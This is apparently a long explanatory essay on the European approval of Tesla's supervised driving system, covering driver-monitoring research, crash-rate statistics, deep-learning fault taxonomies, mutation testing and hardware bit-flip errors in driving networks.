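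The Dutch transport minister, Vincent Karremans, answered questions about this in parliament on 16 June. According to the record of the session, Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, he conceded that one could question Tesla's figures but denied that RDW had used them in its assessment. RDW did use other data from Tesla, after checking how the company had collected it. Karremans declined to consult ETSC and did not promise to give parliament RDW's full data, which he said might be commercially sensitive.

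### Twelve countries and a possible vote

Lithuania was the first country to accept the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia. Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Latvia, Slovakia and Slovenia did so later, and Italy joined on 19 November 2026, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026). Italy requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, while the Netherlands allows hands-free driving with the same system.

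EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The twelve countries that allow TAD have 28.6 per cent, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4 per cent. Ireland, with about 1 per cent, would be the fifteenth country, but the population share would still be below 65 per cent. Finland's transport agency has publicly pointed out that a country that accepts the system at home may still vote against it in the committee.

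Much of the dispute concerns the speed offset, a setting that lets the driver make the car exceed the speed limit it has recognised. The offset could initially reach 50 per cent, which allowed 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. Germany objected to this setting and to the name Full Self-Driving. Its transport ministry wrote on 6 October that it supported rapid European approval, and on 3 November RDW confirmed that Tesla had changed the name and cut the maximum offset to 10 per cent. UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* reports that the offset now also returns to zero whenever the car starts.

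Sweden's Transport Administration had opposed approval unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits, according to TechCentral.ie, which cited a letter obtained by Reuters. A 10 per cent offset does not meet that demand. ETSC argues that Regulation No. 171 forbids any such preset offset, and on 1 December it again asked governments not to approve the system.

France had raised concerns about speeding and driver attention, and on 18 November its transport ministry still said it was too early to take a position. In early December the minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that France would vote in favour. According to AutoSpies' *BREAKING! France Flips To Yes* (2026), he cited technical changes, guarantees from Tesla, and road tests that the testing company UTAC ran in August and September.

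ETSC knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected, and says the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority. But the committee discussed the system in June and October without voting, and the agenda for 15 December lists only a "possible vote".

The cap on the offset also depends on the car recognising the right limit. In July the Belgian road safety group Johanna.be tested the system in Brussels on 29 stretches of road with a 30 km/h limit. It broke the limit on 16 of them, with an average speed of 44 km/h. A car at that speed has more than twice the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h. The system often displayed the wrong limit. If it mistakes a 30 km/h limit for 50, an offset of 10 per cent would let it drive at 55. The test was small and run by a campaign group, and Tesla has since changed the software, but an authority could easily repeat the test.

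### What the driver sees and what the camera checks

The car's screen shows the driver the road users the car has detected, its intended path, its speed and the speed limit. According to *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, an update that RDW approved in November makes the limit sign flash red when the car exceeds the limit and requires the driver to turn a scroll wheel to confirm a higher maximum. These signals help with speeding but do not warn the driver when the network is about to misjudge a junction.

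Tesla's 2024 release notes for version 12 of FSD described a single end-to-end network for city driving, and the European software probably has a similar design. With such a network, a cyclist drawn on the screen may have no effect on the car's path, so the driver still has to watch how the car behaves.

The car's sensors monitor whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver looks inattentive, the car warns them until they show that they are paying attention. After repeated lapses, the driver temporarily cannot switch the system on. If the driver does not respond to the warnings, Regulation No. 171 requires the car to come to a stop.

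Živě.cz's *Autonomní Tesly budou příští rok jezdit i v Evropě* (2024) explained that the draft of that regulation called for a prompt after the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about five seconds, followed by a sound or vibration. TAD does not normally require hands on the wheel, so more of the driver monitoring depends on the camera. ETSC asked whether one free hand is enough and what happens when the driver is holding a phone.

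The November update made the monitoring stricter. Warnings now come earlier, and a driver who is distracted during a manoeuvre immediately gets a full strike, a penalty that counts towards a lock-out. Above 130 km/h the driver must hold the wheel, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. ETSC says that RDW should not have allowed hands-free driving at such speeds, because the UN rules already forbade it and Tesla had never asked for an exemption.

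As in a Level 3 handover, the camera shows only where the driver is looking. Regulation No. 171 states that monitoring systems are "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

### How long the driver has to catch a mistake

Suppose a car is approaching a red light at 50 km/h and the network has not detected the light. If the car normally brakes at 3 m/s², it should start braking about 32 metres before the stop line. Until then, the driver cannot tell from the car's motion whether it will stop. With emergency braking at 8 m/s², the driver needs about 12 metres to stop. That leaves 20 metres, or 1.4 seconds, for the driver to notice that the car is not braking and press the pedal.

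In general, the time available is

t = (v / 2) · (1/a − 1/b)

where v is the speed, a is the car's normal braking and b is the hardest braking the driver can achieve. With the same braking figures, the driver has 2.9 seconds at 100 km/h but only 0.9 seconds at 30 km/h. A slower car does less harm in a collision, but its driver has less time to recognise that it is not going to stop. This is a serious objection to treating city streets as a simple extension of the motorway.

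Even an attentive driver often needs more than a second to brake for something unexpected. A driver who glances at the navigation map for two seconds may miss the chance to stop, and a glance that short does not trigger a warning from the camera. Steering errors can be as sudden. A car that swerves with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² moves a metre in one second, which on a narrow road may take it into the path of oncoming traffic.

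The driver can gain time by braking before it is clear that the car has made a mistake. A cautious driver might do so at every red light, but would then be doing most of the driving and would soon stop using the system. Most people will wait a little longer each time the car brakes correctly. This is reasonable given what they have seen, but it uses up the time they need to brake when the car does not.

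### How supervision decays

*Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021) measured this change in 20 volunteers. Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the study. Ten of the volunteers drove a Volvo with a system that kept the car in the centre of its lane. While using it, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as taking their hands off the wheel or using a phone, at the end of the month as at the beginning. Once used to the system, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The sample was small, but each driver served as their own comparison.

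In a 2024 IIHS study, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues gave 14 people a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler assistance system, and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles. They usually responded within seconds by moving the wheel. After the first week, fewer warnings went beyond the first stage, but the drivers did not become correspondingly more attentive. They had learned to stop the warnings and then return to what they were doing. About half of the warnings went to people who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

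A cabin camera should monitor a driver's attention better than a sensor in the steering column, because the driver cannot pass its check by nudging the wheel. Still, drivers have found ways to get around cameras too. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 11 of 14 American driver-assistance systems as poor, including both of Tesla's. Those ratings do not cover the stricter European software of 2026.

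The best evidence about what monitoring can restore comes from a test-track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Trent Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a highly reliable system for about half an hour as it followed another car, which then swerved to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had explained the system's limits in advance, yet many drivers expected the car to deal with the object and realised too late that it would not.

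This experiment gives strong reason to doubt that monitoring drivers' eyes can make their supervision reliable. More than a quarter of the drivers crashed even though the monitoring worked as intended. The obstacle was staged to surprise them, so that share does not predict how often owners will crash.

A better network can make the car more dangerous if the driver pays less attention as a result. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the network makes a serious mistake every 1,000 km and the driver misses one mistake in 1,000. The car then crashes once every million kilometres. If an improved network makes a mistake only every 10,000 km, but the driver relaxes and misses one in 50, the car crashes every 500,000 km, twice as often as before. Improving the network still helps if attention falls more slowly than the error rate, but researchers have to measure this with real owners over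 months. Professional drivers can lose attention too, as the test operator did in Uber's fatal crash of 2018.

ETSC cites 2024 IIHS research that found little evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, linked two fatal crashes to overreliance on assisted driving. According to ETSC's letter to transport ministers, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), the board described such systems as convenience features rather than safety improvements.

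### The American recall and investigations

In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars after the US federal regulator, NHTSA, found that drivers did not always pay enough attention when Autopilot was steering. The remedy was a software update with more controls and alerts (Klender, *Tesla Autopilot ‘recall’ won’t make it to the Netherlands*).

RDW planned no recall in Europe. Reuters' *Dutch vehicle authority RDW says no Tesla recall planned in Europe* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who said that the European cars had different functions, driver monitoring and warnings. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the American remedy was adequate, because cars that had received it continued to crash.

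Two further investigations concern FSD itself, and ETSC still listed both on 1 December 2026. NHTSA opened one, covering nearly three million cars, in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights. In March 2026 it moved the other to an engineering analysis, in which it gathers technical evidence for a possible recall. This analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. NHTSA is concerned that the system does not always detect when conditions such as glare have degraded its cameras, or does not warn the driver in time.

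The visibility investigation is especially relevant to supervision because if the system does not detect that its cameras' visibility is reduced, it cannot warn the driver. Low sun may also impair the driver's view, so the driver and the system may fail at the same moment.

RDW says that the American and European versions are not comparable, and they do differ. Tesla recently relaxed its attention reminders in the United States, while European drivers now get earlier ones. American crash counts therefore cannot be applied directly to Dutch roads, and any American safety record Tesla has compiled is also weak evidence for the European version. A fault in how the network recognises lights or glare could still exist in both versions, whatever warnings the driver gets. ETSC asked RDW whether it had examined these problems during the approval.

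### What 24 million kilometres can show

In June RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". It did not define a relevant incident. Karremans's phrase in parliament was "zonder noemenswaardige incidenten" (without incidents worth mentioning).

Regulation No. 171 contains one possible definition. It defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision that happens while the system is on and either injures somebody enough to need medical assistance or sets off an airbag or similar protection. That definition would exclude a car that ran a red light without hitting anything, or one whose driver braked just in time. According to ETSC, Dutch drivers had already filmed the system crossing solid lane lines, so RDW evidently did not regard every traffic violation as relevant.

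The value of the record depends heavily on how a collision is defined. Suppose ordinary cars have one collision of the kind in the regulation every two million kilometres. At that rate, 24 million kilometres would produce about 12, including those in which another driver hit the Tesla, and the chance of having none would be about six in a million. A true record of zero would then be remarkable, but a simpler explanation might be that RDW counted only collisions it blamed on the system.

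The distance driven is far too short to show much about deaths. By the 3/n rule, 24 million kilometres without a death would be consistent with a rate of up to 125 deaths per billion kilometres, at 95 per cent confidence. Statistics Netherlands counted 675 road deaths in 2024, and motor vehicles cover roughly 140 billion kilometres a year in the country. That gives about five deaths per billion kilometres, so the upper limit is about 25 times the ordinary rate. Some of those killed were cyclists in crashes that involved no car, so the ratio would probably be higher in a proper comparison.

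At the ordinary rate of five deaths per billion kilometres, 24 million kilometres of driving would result in 0.12 deaths on average. Even a system ten times as deadly would cover that distance without a death about three times in ten. To show that its rate is no higher than the ordinary one, the fleet would have to drive 600 million kilometres without a death, which would take about four and a half years at its average pace between April and June.

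A larger fleet would reach that distance sooner. Tesla reported more than 70,000 users by 1 September, according to UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026), and approval across the EU would add many more. But the update that RDW approved in November included a general overhaul of the driving model, so the 24 million kilometres were driven with older software.

The kilometres were also driven by inexperienced users. They average 600 km for each of the 40,000 cars, too little for most drivers to settle into the habits that IIHS observed over a month. It is also unclear from RDW's wording whether the system was steering for the whole distance. If it was steering for only half, the upper limit on the death rate doubles to 250 per billion kilometres.

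RDW is well placed to settle these points because it has increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly. Without disclosing how the network works, it could publish the distance driven with the system on, every collision regardless of fault, and the number of times drivers took over to prevent a collision. Grouping the takeovers by how long each owner had used the system could also show whether drivers intervened later as they came to trust the car.

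## Bug studies: faults made in designing, training and installing a network

A driver who brakes for a red light that the network missed prevents a crash, but the fault remains in every car with that software. To remove it, engineers have to find the mistake that caused it. Two studies, published within a year of each other, collected such mistakes from developers' own records. One covers deep learning in general and the other two complete driving systems. They found very different faults, largely because they looked in different places.

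### What developers wrote down and what they said

For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) first read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and discussions from the code-sharing site GitHub and the programming help site Stack Overflow. Only 149 concerned a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners then added 226 instances. The final classification has 92 types of fault in five groups: the structure of the network, the shape and format of its data, training, the use of graphics chips, and calls to software libraries.

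The written records and the interviews hardly overlap. Data arrays of the wrong shape came up 21 times in the records and 5 times in the interviews. Wrong labels came up once in the records and 12 times in the interviews, and a shortage of training data came up only in the interviews, 14 times. An array of the wrong shape usually stops the program with an error message, which a programmer can paste into a question online. With wrong labels, the network still trains and runs but performs worse, and people answering questions online can do little to help.

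Humbatova and colleagues then asked 21 other developers which faults they had encountered. The last two columns cover only those who had encountered the fault.

| Fault in | Had met it | Called it critical | High effort to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 95% | 61% | 78% |
| Preparation of the data | 86% | 28% | 33% |
| Network type and overall structure | 81% | 13% | 19% |
| Loss function | 65% | 31% | 31% |
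| Validation and testing | 60% | 25% | 33% |
| Activation function | 43% | 0% | 11% |
| A missing, redundant or wrong layer | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is based on about five people, but the top row is clear enough. The developers found that bad data was both the most common fault and the hardest to repair. The interviewees worked in fields from finance to medical imaging, so the figures do not measure how often these faults occur in cars.

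### 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware

*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examined Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, an open-source project, both staged systems designed for Level 4. The researchers collected bug fixes that the projects had accepted by mid-2019. Two people separately labelled each bug by its cause, its symptom and the part of the software it affected.

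Of the 499 bugs, 139 came from wrongly implemented algorithms and 136 from wrong configuration, such as settings for building and installing the software. The most common single symptom was that the software would not build (81 bugs). Another 140 bugs directly affected driving, for example the car's speed or lane position, and 90 of those were in the planner. Only five reports explicitly mentioned safety or security, although Garcia and colleagues thought many of the driving bugs were probably safety-critical too. The totals count some bugs more than once, and without repeats Autoware has 211 bugs instead of 256.

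None of the 13 causes is a training fault. The "data" category contains ten bugs in data structures and type conversions, not in training images. Apollo used neural networks to detect objects, and somebody must have made mistakes in training them. The method would probably have missed those mistakes, because a developer who corrects 10,000 labels may deliver the repair as a new file of weights, which looks like an ordinary update. An assessor therefore cannot take a short list of recorded bugs as evidence that a network was well trained.

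### What newer counts add

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) extended the work on Apollo and Autoware to 1,331 fixes made by November 2023. Changes to path planning were the largest group, at 22.9 per cent of the repair patterns, and corrections to how data passes through the software made up 13.6 per cent. The study included only fixes that changed a single file, so it too would miss most repairs to training.

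The open-source driver-assistance system openpilot relies more heavily on one large network. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study by Tang and colleagues of 235 openpilot bugs. Interfaces with different car models accounted for 31 per cent of the bugs and planning and control for 26 per cent, so the network, the hardware and the display together accounted for at most 43 per cent.

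There seems to be no comparable count for a fully end-to-end driving model, and the older figures do not apply to one. Chen and colleagues found 98 fixes to the code that the two systems use to avoid obstacles, but an end-to-end network has no such code. If it passes too close to parked cars, the maker has to change the training data or the loss function and retrain it, which may change everything else the network does.

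### Faults in the design

The design of a network includes its layers, their sizes and the activation function, which turns each unit's weighted sum into its output. A wrong layer can discard information required for the task. For instance, a layer that records whether a lane line is present but not where it is makes accurate steering impossible. The network then has a large error even on the training images. An engineer can test for this by training the network on just 20 images. If it cannot memorise them, something in the design or the training program is probably wrong.

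A network that is too large may instead have a small error on training images and a large one on new images. One developer whom Humbatova and colleagues interviewed started with at least four layers in each half of a network and got better results with half as many.

An unsuitable activation function can make some outputs impossible. For example, negative steering values might mean left, while the network's last unit uses ReLU, a common function that sets negative results to zero. The car will then steer well on right-hand bends but go straight on at left-hand ones. If most of the test road is straight, the average error will still look small. Scoring left and right bends separately would reveal the fault.

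The same function can cause units to stop learning. For example, suppose a unit computes 0.8x − 0.3, where x is between 0 and 1, and outputs zero whenever the result is negative. If one overlarge training step changes the −0.3 to −2, the result is negative for every possible x, so the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then no longer affect the network's error, so the training program doesn't adjust them, and the unit stays at zero.

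A few such units do little harm, but many leave the network with less capacity than its designer intended and make training stall early. An engineer can find them by running a large sample of images and listing the units that never respond. Such a unit may also start responding again on the road. If a camera fault produces x = 3, for example, the unit outputs 0.4, which the later layers have not learned to handle.

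### Faults in the data and the training

The loss function measures the error that training is meant to reduce, and a poor choice can reward bad driving. For example, half the drivers in the recordings might pass an obstacle on the left, with a steering value of −0.5, and half on the right, with +0.5. A common loss function squares the difference between the network's steering and the driver's. If the network always steers right, its average loss is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. If it goes straight on, the loss is only 0.25, so training favours driving into the obstacle. Because the loss looks satisfactory, the maker needs a closed-loop simulation to see the collision.

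With unbalanced data, a network can score well even if it never detects the rare classes. If 990 of 1,000 labelled road users are cars and 10 are cyclists, a network that classifies everything as a car is 99 per cent accurate. Testers can reveal this problem by reporting the share of real cyclists that the network detects.

Wrong labels are harder to catch, because the same annotators or software often label the test images too. In openpilot, the software that produced the training labels marked sunlight reflecting off the bonnet as a white line, so the driving network learned to predict a lane line in the middle of the road. The developers recognised the cause when they looked at several training examples with the same flaw. They retrained the labelling software on corrected examples and then trained a new driving network.

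A maker can look for wrong labels by having other people relabel a random sample without seeing the first labels. Heat maps can help to choose more images to check. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, note that if the network's answer differs from the label but the heat map highlights a sensible area, the label may be wrong.

Test data that leaks into training can also inflate a test score. This can easily happen by accident with video from a car. At 30 images a second and 50 km/h, the car moves 46 centimetres between images, so consecutive images are almost identical. If a programmer puts a random tenth of the images in the test set, about 99 per cent of them will have the image just before or after them in the training set. The network can then score well by memorising the road, but do much worse in another town. Splitting the data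 by whole journeys, and preferably by place, prevents most of this leakage.

Kuwajima and colleagues, who worked at the car-parts maker DENSO, point out that even when training and test images are kept separate, they usually come from the same collection, which may not resemble the roads where the car will drive. They propose that the maker first specify the test conditions, for example 40 per cent fine days, 30 per cent fine nights, 20 per cent rainy days and 10 per cent rainy nights, and then collect images to match. The maker would also set a separate target for each condition, so that good results on fine days could not make up for poor ones on rainy nights.

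### Faults in the installation

A sound network can fail if the car's software prepares images differently from the training software. Suppose one unit sets the steering by computing tanh(0.8x − 0.3), where x is the brightness of a small patch of the image. The result lies between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). The training software divided every pixel value by 255, so x ran from 0 to 1. If the programmer who writes the car's camera software forgets this division, x runs from 0 to 255 instead.

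| Brightness from the camera | Steering with division by 255 | Steering without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| 3 | −0.28 | 0.97 |
| 127.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 255 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

For a mid-grey patch, x should be 0.5 and the steering 0.1, a slight turn to the right. The installed software instead passes 127.5 as x, and the car steers fully right. Almost any patch brighter than black has the same effect. No error message appears, because 127.5 is a valid number and the calculation still runs.

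The first drive on a test track would expose this fault, so smaller mismatches are more likely to reach customers. If the installed software makes every image slightly too bright, so that x is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the steering is 0.18 instead of 0.10. The car still drives, but it turns too sharply in some scenes. A check that x lies between 0 and 1 would catch the missing division but not the extra brightness. A better test is to run the same few hundred stored images through both the training software and the installed software, and compare the numbers after each step.

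A developer interviewed by Humbatova and colleagues had loaded images with their colour channels in the wrong place in the array. The program still ran, and the developer said they did not understand how.

Compressing the network to fit the car's chip can also damage it. A common method stores each weight as one of 255 evenly spaced values instead of a precise decimal. If the largest weight in a layer is 1, the values are about 0.008 apart, and a weight of 0.03 is stored as 0.031. A single weight of 10 would widen the spacing to about 0.08, so the weight of 0.03 would round to zero, as can many other small weights.

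Removing weights from a network may barely change its average score, even if those weights distinguished a cyclist from a signpost at dusk. The maker should therefore run the original and reduced networks on the same images and examine every case where their decisions differ. This test should use the actual chip, because its arithmetic may differ from a simulation's.

Other installation faults lie entirely outside the network. Chen and colleagues describe one in the handling of traffic lights. The software was supposed to discard the latest perception message if it was too old, but it discarded the signals from an external source instead and kept using the outdated perception data. A car with this fault could respond to a light's previous state, even though the network had read the light correctly. Testing the network alone would not reveal the fault, but pausing the perception messages in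 simulation would.

### Planting faults to test the tests

All these checks depend on test data that can expose the fault. In mutation testing, an engineer assesses the test data by planting a fault and seeing whether the results get worse. If they do not, the test data would probably miss the same fault made by accident.

The planted faults should resemble real ones. Humbatova and colleagues compared their 92 types with the faults that earlier tools could plant, and only six of the types had a counterpart. Some tools randomly altered the weights of a finished network, which matched none of the 92 types and is closer to the hardware errors that DriveFI, another research tool, injects. In 2021 Humbatova, Jahangirova and Paolo Tonella published DeepCrime, which plants faults modelled on real ones, such as wrong labels, missing training data or a different loss function.

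Training starts from random weights, so two copies of a network score differently even if neither has a fault. DeepCrime therefore trains several copies with the planted fault and several without, and checks whether their scores differ by more than chance would explain and by enough to matter.

Suppose a planted fault labels some training cyclists as pedestrians, and the resulting networks miss an extra quarter of all cyclists. If the test set has 10,000 road users, of whom 20 are cyclists, the fault adds five mistakes and lowers the score by 0.05 percentage points. Nobody will notice that drop if the scores of networks trained without the fault already differ by 0.2 points. If 2,000 of the 10,000 road users were cyclists, the same fault would lower the score by five percentage points. The engineer learns that the test set needs more cyclists and a separate score for them.

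The main drawback is that, with ten copies, each planted fault requires ten more training runs, which is practical for a network as small as PilotNet but hardly for a model like Alpamayo. Real faults may also be messier than planted ones. The collection in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) includes a network with four faults at once, in its activation function, loss function, learning rate and length of training. Many networks in that collection are tiny, and one had 13 training examples, so it is uncertain how far conclusions drawn from them apply to a car. Zampetti (2022), building on Garcia's study, adds that general catalogues of planted faults may miss problems with sensors and their interfaces, so driving software may need its own catalogue.

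### Changing the image when nobody knows the right answer

For most road images, nobody has recorded the correct steering angle. DeepTest, which Yuchi Tian and colleagues published in 2018, gets around this by comparing the network with itself. It takes a real image, adds fog or rain, blurs it or changes its brightness, and runs the network on both versions. The road has not moved, so the steering should stay nearly the same:

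(θ − θ′)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ is the steering angle for the original image and θ′ the angle for the altered one. MSE is the network's average squared error on ordinary labelled images, and the tester chooses λ. If the MSE is 4 and λ is 5, the angle may change by up to √20, or about 4.5 degrees. DeepTest reported thousands of violations in three networks that had done well in a public driving competition. The count is not a failure rate, because it depends on λ and on how realistic the fog is.

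This test can miss a fault that makes the output nearly constant. The unit with the missing division outputs 1.00 for nearly every image, foggy or clear, so it passes. A tester also needs alterations that should change the output. Mirroring an image turns a left-hand bend into a right-hand one, so the steering should reverse. The faulty unit would steer fully right both times and fail. The mirror test would also catch the network that cannot steer left.

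### Sorting failures by what they have in common

A large test may produce thousands of wrong outputs, far too many for engineers to study one by one. Fahmy (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair*, developed several ways to sort them. One of them, HUDD, works as follows:

1. Collect the images on which the network failed.
2. For each image, calculate how much every unit in the network contributed to the output.
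3. Group images for which these patterns are similar.
4. Have an engineer look at each group and work out what its images share.
5. Search a pool of new images for ones close to the groups, and add them to the training data.

A second method, SAFE, forms groups without access to the network's internals, which would suit an assessor whose supplier keeps them secret. A third, SEDE, uses a simulator to describe the dangerous conditions as explicit rules, for example that the network fails when the head is turned more than 40 degrees and the light comes from behind. Fahmy tested the methods on seven automotive networks defined with the sensor company IEE, including some that estimate where a person is looking, a task that driver monitoring depends on.

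A group of missed cyclists at dusk shows the conditions in which the network fails, but not the fault behind the failures, so Fahmy's term "root cause clusters" claims a little too much. The fault could be wrong labels, too few examples or a camera setting that darkens the image. More dusk images would help if there were too few examples, but would do little about the camera setting, and would make the labelling problem worse if the same annotators labelled them. Engineers should therefore check the labels and the image preparation for each group before they retrain the network.

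### What retraining can break

A programmer who corrects one line in a staged system can often work out which other functions use it. A neural network offers no such boundary, because the same weights serve many purposes. As an invented example, suppose a network brakes when this score is above zero:

score = w · (thin upright shape) + (movement) − 1.5

At first w is 2. A cyclist at dusk measures 0.6 for shape and 0.1 for movement, so the score is −0.2 and the car does not brake. Retraining on more cyclists raises w to 2.5 and the score to 0.1, so the car brakes. But a lamp post on a bend measures 0.7 for shape and 0 for movement. Its score rises from −0.1 to 0.25, so the car now brakes for the lamp post too.

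Research reviewed in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) suggests that the side effects of repairing a neural network are a real problem. Islam and colleagues found that developers who repair a network may introduce new bugs and new vulnerabilities to manipulated inputs. Pan found that a repair can either raise or lower a network's robustness.

A new network can fail less often overall than the old one but still fail in scenes the old one handled correctly. Suppose the old network fails in 200 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one in 150. The new network may have repaired 50 scenes and broken none, or repaired 120 and broken 70. The maker should list every new failure and judge how dangerous each one is. Seventy gentle but needless slowdowns may be acceptable if the new network detects 120 cyclists that the old one missed, but 70 missed pedestrians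 are not.

Some of the changes may have nothing to do with the repair. If the maker retrains the old network on the old data with different random starting weights, that alone may make it fail in 60 scenes it used to handle correctly. To make this comparison, the maker needs a full record of how the old network was trained. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend recording the network's structure, the training data, the settings, the initial weights and the seeds of the random number generator.

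After retraining, the maker has to repeat every test whose result depended on the weights, including the scores for each class and condition, the closed-loop simulations, the transformed-image tests and the comparison between the full and compressed versions. The maker also has to recalibrate the confidence scores and any run-time monitors that use the network's internal values. If the retrained network is the detector in a staged system, the planner needs retesting too, because the detector's mistakes have changed and the planner may have been tuned to the old ones. Evidence about the brakes or the camera's waterproofing still holds.

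Replaying recordings on a computer makes part of the retesting after retraining affordable, because no car has to be driven. If the new network correctly handles 30,000 randomly chosen scenes that the old one also handled correctly, the maker can be 95 per cent confident that retraining broke fewer than one in 10,000 such scenes, by the same calculation as for failure-free driving. But in a replay the recorded car follows its old path whatever the new network outputs, so small steering errors cannot build up as they would on the road. To check for that build-up, the maker still needs simulation and some real driving with the new version.

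## DriveFI: hardware errors injected into driving software

A network that has passed every test after retraining can still go wrong if a hardware error in the car's computer changes one of its numbers. DriveFI, a research tool that a group from the University of Illinois and NVIDIA presented in 2019, deliberately corrupts driving software to find out which errors are dangerous. It found hundreds of dangerous errors in a few hours, while weeks of random corruption found none. How far these results apply to real cars depends on whether real chips produce the errors that DriveFI injects.

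### How a stored bit flips

Neutrons from cosmic rays constantly reach the ground. If one hits an atom inside a chip, it can release enough charge to flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Engineers call this a transient fault because rewriting the correct value repairs the bit. A permanent fault is physical damage, such as a wire stuck at 0, caused by ageing or a manufacturing defect. Some defects cause errors only under certain heat or electrical stress (*LLM-PRISM*, 2026), so a garage may be unable to reproduce them.

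*Trikarenos* (2024) reports how often neutrons flipped bits in the on-chip memory of one experimental chip. Its figures correspond to one flip per bit every 4.6 trillion hours at ground-level radiation in New York. If a car had 100 million unprotected bits of such memory, one would flip about every 46,000 hours of driving. Few drivers would ever experience a flip, but a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would have about two a day.

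Many bit flips have no effect, and others crash the program, which at least alerts the rest of the system. The hardest outcome to handle is silent data corruption, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a wrong result without any indication from the hardware. Neural networks are prone to it because almost every pattern of bits is a valid number, so if a weight changes, the program calculates with the new value.

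### What one flip does to 0.5

A common format stores each number in 32 bits: one for the sign s, eight for the exponent e, and 23 for a fraction m between 0 and 1. The value is

(−1)ˢ · (1 + m) · 2^(e − 127)

For 0.5, s and m are 0 and e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit (e becomes 254) | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
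| Second exponent bit (e becomes 62) | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Last bit of the fraction | about 0.5 + 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes nearly all weights, so flipping it makes the weight enormous. The next three bits are almost always 1, and flipping one of them only shrinks the weight. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) flipped random weight bits in three image classifiers. A single flip caused errors on 1.8 to 2.4 per cent of the images that the networks had classified correctly, and over 99 per cent of those errors came from the top exponent bit. Since only one bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, more than half of the flips to that bit must have caused an error.

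A bit flip cannot change an 8-bit integer so drastically. If each step stands for 1/128, the network stores a weight of 0.5 as 64. Flipping the sign bit gives −64, or −0.5, and flipping the next bit gives 0. No flip can change the weight by more than 1. But the chip usually adds the products of 8-bit numbers in a 32-bit register. A flip near the top of that register can change the sum by more than a billion steps, although the software limits the damage if it then converts the sum back to 8 bits.

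### Where a huge value stops and where it spreads

Suppose one result in a convolutional layer is 0.5 and its three neighbours are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. The activation function sets negative results to zero, and a pooling step then keeps only the largest of the four.

| Flip in the 0.5 | Result | After activation | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Last bit | 0.50000006 | 0.50000006 | 0.6 |
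| Sign | −0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The network masks the first two flips completely, because pooling would have discarded the 0.5 anyway. Max pooling selects the huge value, however, and passes it to the next layer. If the original result had been −0.5, the same flip would have made it hugely negative, and the activation function would have set it to zero. Average pooling would not help with a huge positive value, since a quarter of 1.7 × 10³⁸ is still huge.

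In the next layer, every unit that multiplies the huge value by a positive weight also produces a huge result. A unit with a negative weight outputs zero, whatever else is in the image. If a result exceeds about 3.4 × 10³⁸, the chip records infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, the code for "not a number". Software can easily check for infinity or NaN. But if the last unit limits its output to between −1 and 1, as the steering unit with the missing division did, the car may steer fully right on a valid value of 1.

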